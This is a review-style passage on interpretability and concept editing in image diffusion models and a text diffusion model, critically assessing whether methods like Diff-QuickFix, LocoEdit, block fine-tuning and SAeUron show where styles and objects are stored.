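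Roy expects the middle layers to be important in other architectures too, arguing that all information must pass through the middle of a U-Net. But skip connections carry information around the middle, and removing mid.0's update in SDXL Turbo had subtle effects. The ablations may not be equivalent, since Roy describes removing the layers' outputs completely, while Surkov and colleagues deleted only what the block adds to the stream. Still, the SDXL Turbo result is a good reason not to assume that the middle is critical in every U-Net.

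Two other checks in the study do not show whether attention heads would keep their roles if the network were retrained. Roy compared saved versions of the network from epochs 5 to 25 and found that the patterns of its attention heads became more stable, with a correlation of 0.72 between epochs 5 and 25 and 0.94 between epochs 20 and 25. These figures come from one training run, and another run might settle on different patterns. The average attention entropy, a measure of how widely attention spreads, also varied by only 0.5% across the five seeds, but an average can stay the same while individual heads exchange roles. Heads in the same layer start out interchangeable, so head 3 in one network may correspond to head 6 in another, and researchers have to match heads by their behaviour before comparing them. Blocks are easier to compare because each has a fixed place in the network.

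### A diffusion model that writes text

Diffusion models for text provide a more distant comparison. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, 2026) studied a Google DeepMind model that starts with 256 random tokens and can revise any of them at every denoising step. They used the *logit lens*, which passes an internal vector through a language model's output layer to show which words the vector would make most likely.

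The tool worked well on the information that DiffusionGemma passes from one step to the next. Along with the current text, each step passes on

$$S^t = \text{softmax}(\hat\ell^t)\,W_E$$

where $\hat\ell^t$ holds the model's scores for every possible token and $W_E$ holds the vectors that represent those tokens. $S^t$ is therefore a weighted average of token vectors. When the researchers kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 0.03, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They also looked at what the tokens above 0.03 were, on 800 user prompts. Even in the earliest steps, more than 85% of them matched or resembled a word in the final text at the same position or nearby.

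The team "struggled to get the logit lens working well" on the intermediate layers within a denoising step. They mention this only briefly, in a list of open problems, and give no measurements, so it is weak evidence about the layers themselves. They suggest trying the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer and might work where the logit lens didn't. Still, it makes sense that these layers are harder to read than $S^t$, which passes between steps. The model builds $S^t$ out of token vectors, but nothing forces its intermediate layers to use the same format, so being able to read $S^t$ doesn't mean that one can read the blocks that produced it.

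DiffusionGemma also shows why one step may not represent the others. Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to put the answer before the reasoning. At step 4 its leading answer was 9, but by step 7 it had filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8. In another task, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of certain 3s. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, worked out the later terms, and then replaced the 3 with "Gold", so the finished text didn't show that the digit had been there.

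The researchers describe the temporary 3 as causally necessary, but their evidence comes from watching the predictions change. A direct test would be to prevent the 3 from appearing at the intermediate steps and check whether the later terms go wrong. For future work, they list activation patching across denoising steps and asking whether some components specialise in early or late steps.

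## Using located blocks to control the output

Many localisation studies end by editing the located blocks so that the model stops drawing Van Gogh's style, or learns to draw a particular dog, and present the success as further evidence that they found the right place. A successful edit shows that the content can be controlled from those blocks, but it is weaker evidence that the blocks held the content beforehand, because an edit can do more than remove what a block was contributing.

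Suppose ten blocks each add 1 to a score for Van Gogh's style. Withholding the artist's name from two of them lowers the score from 10 to 8, so those two clearly don't account for the style. But retraining the same two blocks to contribute −4 each would lower the score to 0 and remove the style completely, and retraining any other two blocks would work just as well.

### Rewriting one matrix in the text encoder

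Diff-QuickFix, from the 2023 causal tracing study by Basu and colleagues, edits the one component that tracing identified in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. It changes only that layer's output matrix, $W$, which converts the result of the attention operation into the layer's output.

The method needs $N$ pairs of captions, such as one that names Van Gogh and a neutral one. For pair $i$, $k_i$ is the vector that reaches the matrix when the encoder reads the first caption, and $v_i$ is what the original matrix $W_0$ produces for the second. The new matrix minimises

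$$\sum_i \|Wk_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W_0\|^2$$

The first term makes the artist's name produce what the neutral words used to produce, and the second keeps the matrix close to the original. The problem has an exact solution, so no training is necessary:

$$W = \Big(\lambda W_0 + \sum_i v_i k_i^T\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

Computing it takes less than a second, which Basu and colleagues put at about a thousand times faster than editing by fine-tuning.

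With a single pair, the solution also shows what happens to any other input $x$:

$$Wx = W_0x + \frac{k \cdot x}{\lambda + \|k\|^2}\,\big(v - W_0k\big)$$

Other names therefore shift in proportion to their overlap with the edited one. If, hypothetically, Monet's vector had the same length as Van Gogh's and a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it, Monet would receive about 60% of the change. Basu and colleagues report that removing Van Gogh's style did not harm Monet's, so the overlap seems tolerable in practice. They also removed up to ten styles and objects at once, with CLIP scores similar to those of single edits.

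The edit can also replace facts. When it changed the president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the CLIP score for the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

The formula can be solved for the output matrix of any layer, so being able to compute an edit doesn't show where the content is. Comparing the edit's effects across layers is more informative. The CLIP score for the unwanted content fell when the edit was made in the encoder's first self-attention layer, which tracing had identified, but stayed high when the edit was repeated in each of the other 11. This is the most complete comparison of edit locations in the studies discussed here. However, tracing identified only one layer, and a random choice would have matched the best layer for editing one time in 12.

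The layer's position may also explain the result. The tokens of a name first exchange information in the first self-attention layer, and every later layer builds on that exchange. By the eighth layer, the previous seven have already added information about Van Gogh, and an edit there doesn't remove it. The first layer is therefore a good place to block a name's effect, whatever that layer stores. The U-Net has to produce the brushstrokes, and Diff-QuickFix doesn't change the U-Net's weights. The edit seems to disconnect the name from the style while leaving the model able to paint in that style.

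### Rewriting the located cross-attention layers

In the 2024 study, Basu and colleagues moved the edit into the U-Net. LocoEdit rewrites the key and value matrices of the few cross-attention layers that LocoGen had located by swapping prompts. Each row of a matrix $A$ is the encoding of the last subject token in a prompt with the content, and the matching row of $B$ comes from a prompt without it. For each located layer, LocoEdit looks for the new key matrix $W$ that minimises

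$$\|AW - BW_0\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W_0\|^2$$

where $W_0$ is the layer's original key matrix. The solution is

$$W = \big(A^TA + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\big(A^TBW_0 + \lambda W_0\big)$$

and the value matrix gets the same treatment. Basu and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.01 in every model.

The edits worked in four of the five models. These four performed similarly on facts, but on style the CLIP score fell further in some than in others. The table shows these results alongside human ratings of how far the prompt swap removed or replaced the content by withholding it from the located layers.

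| Model | Prompt swaps rated 4 or 5 out of 5 | Drop in style score after LocoEdit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenJourney | 62.42% | among the largest |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 57.58% | among the largest |
| SDXL | 49.70% | smaller |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 43.03% | smaller |
| DeepFloyd | not rated | edits failed |

The two models with the strongest swaps also had the strongest style edits, which suggests that a swap gives some idea of how well an edit will work. The evidence is thin, though, because the ratings combine styles, objects and facts, and because OpenJourney is a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the top two rows describe nearly the same network.

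In DeepFloyd, LocoGen found layers where swapping the prompt changed the picture, but editing those layers produced pictures that no longer made sense. The swap replaces the encoding of every token in the prompt, whereas LocoEdit remaps only the subject's last token and so misses the information that the T5 encoder spreads over the other tokens. Basu and colleagues expect that remapping every token would destroy too much other information. The failed edit is therefore no reason to doubt that LocoGen found the right layers, though successful edits elsewhere don't prove a location either.

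LocoEdit had small side effects on 320 ordinary prompts, such as everyday objects on a beach or in a forest. The average CLIP score (here on a scale a hundred times larger than before) was 30.04 without editing, 29.99 after a style edit and 29.40 after an object edit. With Diff-QuickFix, it was 29.61 after a style edit and 29.32 after an object edit. Editing the U-Net had the clearest advantage for style, where the score fell by 0.05 points instead of 0.43.

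Basu and colleagues also compared editing the located layers with editing all the cross-attention layers. In their example pictures, editing all of them sometimes gave the wrong result for objects and facts that the local edit got right. This shows that editing fewer layers can be better. But they report no edits to equally large windows elsewhere in the network, so we can't tell whether the located layers are the right ones to edit.

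In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the closed-form method LocoEdit removed styles about as well as Diff-QuickFix, another closed-form method, even though LocoEdit rewrites matrices in the U-Net and Diff-QuickFix rewrites a matrix in the text encoder. Either edit is enough to stop a style's name from producing that style, so a working edit can't identify the one place where a model stores a style.

### Fine-tuning nine blocks, or five

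Zarei and colleagues tested whether locating content makes fine-tuning more efficient in PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks. One task was personalisation, which teaches a model to draw a specific subject, such as somebody's dog, from a few photographs. They located the nine blocks that contribute most to the subject's general class (here, dogs) and trained only those.

The other task was removing an artist's style, for which they trained only the top five blocks. The model generates a picture $x$ from a neutral prompt such as "a painting of a harbour", and then trains on that picture under a prompt $c^*$ that names the artist:

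$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c^*, t)\big\|_2^2$$

The model gradually learns to respond to the artist's name as it would to "a painting". Zarei and colleagues trained PixArt-α this way for the 30 artists whose styles it reproduces best.

| Task | Blocks trained | Result compared with training all 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 9 (32%) | better match to the prompt, better preservation of related subjects such as other dog breeds, better image quality |
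| Removing a style | 5 (18%) | comparable removal, better preservation of other styles and of image quality, 15–20% faster, about 30% less memory |

These results are useful to anyone who needs to adapt a model. They provide little evidence about whether the ranking chose the right blocks, because Zarei and colleagues compare the chosen blocks only with training the whole model and report no results for nine or five randomly chosen blocks.

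That control matters because training *any* five blocks would probably bring most of the benefits. The optimiser stores several extra numbers for each weight that it may change, so freezing any 23 blocks of equal size saves the same memory. Freezing most of the weights also limits how far the model can drift, which by itself helps to preserve other styles and image quality. Speed does depend on which blocks one trains, but for a reason unrelated to style. The error signal has to travel back from the output only as far as the earliest block being trained, so five blocks near the output train faster than five near the input.

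This leaves the removal itself as possible evidence for the location. But in the prompt swaps on PixArt-α, five blocks were too few to remove Picasso's or Van Gogh's style, and the same may well be true of some of the 30 best-reproduced artists. If training five blocks still removed those styles, the trained blocks must have learned to counteract what the other blocks supply, as in the example with ten blocks. The removal would then show that five blocks can control a style even though they hold only part of it.

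A suitable control would be to train 20 random sets of five blocks for each of ten artists, which takes 200 short training runs. If the ranking were no better than chance, the located set would beat all 20 random sets for a given artist only about 5% of the time. The comparison should match sets by how well they have removed the style, not by number of training steps. Otherwise a set that trains slowly would appear to preserve other content better just because it had changed less.

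Staniszewski and colleagues compared three-layer groups when fine-tuning SDXL to spell, and their results show that such a control is practical and that the choice of layers can matter. But they studied written words in a U-Net, so their results don't establish whether the choice matters for styles in PixArt-α.

### Reversing features in a single block

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) removes content without changing the model's weights. It trains a sparse autoencoder on one block, finds the features that stand for an unwanted style or object, and reverses those features while the model generates a picture. The paper uses a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had already been fine-tuned on 50 styles and 20 objects for UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing concepts.

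To choose the blocks, they bypassed each cross-attention block in turn and picked the ones whose bypass most damaged the style or the object. They chose up.1.2 for styles and up.1.1 for objects, and the published evidence for the choice is a set of example pictures. Bypassing up.1.2 removed the style almost entirely, so by this test the block is close to necessary for style. Bypassing up.1.1 damaged objects more than bypassing any other block did, but the objects remained visible, so up.1.1 is not close to necessary for them.

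The autoencoders learned from all 50 denoising steps, unlike the one-step dictionaries for SDXL Turbo. To select features, Cywiński and Deja compare each feature's share of total activity in pictures with the concept and in pictures without it. (Surkov and colleagues later used a similar ranking in their own editing benchmark.) If a selected feature $i$ is more active than its average at step $t$, they replace its strength $f_i$ with

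$$f_i' = \gamma_c\,\mu_{i,t}\,f_i$$

where $\mu_{i,t}$ is the feature's average strength in pictures with the concept and $\gamma_c$ is a negative number. For styles, one feature at each step and $\gamma_c = -1$ were enough. Objects took 1.9 features on average, and $\gamma_c$ ranged from −1 to −30.

The benchmark uses classifiers to check whether the unwanted concept has disappeared and whether everything else is still recognisable.

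| Measure | Removing a style | Removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures in which the classifier no longer finds the concept | 96.76% | 84.23% |
| Other concepts of the same kind still recognisable | 98.70% | 90.05% |
| Concepts of the other kind still recognisable | 98.10% | 76.78% |
| Average | 97.85% | 83.69% |

The best of nine competing methods averaged 91.17% for styles. For objects, SAeUron came second to SalUn, a fine-tuning method that averaged 94.28%. The ablations showed a similar pattern, with bypassing the style block having a more complete effect than bypassing the object block. With only two blocks to compare, this similarity could be a coincidence, and the results table doesn't include the same procedure applied to a different block.

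The negative values of $\gamma_c$ also make the results harder to interpret as evidence of storage. A value of 0 would remove a feature's contribution, while a negative value pushes the picture away from the concept. Cywiński and Deja chose a value below −1 for 16 of the 20 objects, though the values aren't directly comparable between objects because the formula also multiplies by the feature's average strength. If other blocks supply much of the object, up.1.1 would have to counteract them, which would fit with objects surviving when that block is removed. Repeating the benchmark with $\gamma_c = 0$ would show how much of the success comes from removing the feature and how much from reversing it.

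The autoencoder also appears to take the block's full output as input, including what earlier blocks added to the residual stream, whereas the dictionaries for SDXL Turbo cover only a block's own update. Reversing a style feature at up.1.2 may therefore act on a style that earlier blocks produced, in which case the block is a good place to control the style even though the style doesn't originate there.

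Control through one block also depends on whether the autoencoder has learned the right features. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on only 25 of the 50 styles, it removed those styles in 99.76% of pictures but the other 25 in only 51.00%. The style edits were also precise, leaving objects recognisable in 98.10% of pictures, so they give no evidence that anyone could control the whole picture through up.1.2.

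Removal may not be permanent either, since Cywiński and Deja report that many methods only mask a concept, which can then return.

### One feature added to 39 layers

Surkov and colleagues edit FLUX by adding the feature at every layer from 18 onwards, so these edits don't control the output through a single block. The residual stream carries each addition forward, and by the end it has received the feature 39 times. Adding the feature at layer 18 alone might or might not produce the same change.

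Two more runs would separate these possibilities. One would add the feature at layer 18 only, at several strengths up to 39 times the original. If this reproduces the edit, layer 18 is sufficient as a point of control. The other would add the feature only from layer 19 onwards. If this works as well as the full version, layer 18 isn't necessary. Layer 18 could be sufficient without being necessary, because a direction that later layers respond to may work wherever it enters the stream.

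### Does a location predict the best place to edit?

Research on language models gives a strong reason to treat locating and editing as separate questions. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, where causal tracing seemed to show where facts were stored. For each fact, they compared how much restoring a layer recovered the right answer with how well editing that layer's weights changed the fact. The tracing results didn't help them choose which layer to edit, and edits often worked well in layers that tracing hadn't favoured.

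They tried several other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing results were related to success in only one of them, where the edited model had to give the correct answer from a corrupted prompt, much as in causal tracing. Even there, the choice of layer to edit predicted success far better than the tracing results did.

One defence of the diffusion studies is that they locate and edit content with much more similar operations. In a prompt swap, a cross-attention layer receives the encoding of a neutral word, $c'$, and computes the key $c'W_0$. After LocoEdit, the same layer receives the encoding of the artist's name, $c$, and computes $cW$, which the edit has made nearly equal to $c'W_0$. The layer gets almost the same keys and values for that token either way, so if the swap removes the style, the edit probably will too. This is consistent with the one exception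 that Hase and colleagues found, in which the edit resembled the method of locating.

But the more similar the two operations are, the less independent evidence the edit provides. LocoEdit's success mostly confirms that a permanent version of the swap works like the temporary one. The reply also doesn't apply to the other studies. Zarei and colleagues ranked blocks by how much the words contribute to the image and then fine-tuned them, while Cywiński and Deja bypassed whole blocks and then reversed individual features. In both cases the two operations differ considerably, so the problem Hase and colleagues found could occur there too.

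Results from Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggest that several places in the network offer some control over objects, and that the best one may depend on the kind of edit. LocoGen's best window for objects doesn't include up.1.1 under any possible layer numbering, yet SAeUron uses that block to remove objects. The two studies used different versions of the model and different objects, so their results don't clearly contradict each other.

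Existing methods can test this. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has only 15 windows of two adjacent cross-attention layers, and LocoGen already gives each a score. A researcher could apply LocoEdit to every window for ten artists with 30 pictures each, producing 4,500 edited pictures. If the windows with the strongest swaps also give the best edits, locating content shows where to edit it, at least for this pair of operations. A rank correlation above about 0.52 would be unlikely to arise by chance if the 15 windows were independent, but neighbouring windows share a layer, so the result should also hold across artists. If many windows edit equally well, LocoEdit's success at the located layers is not evidence that the style is there.
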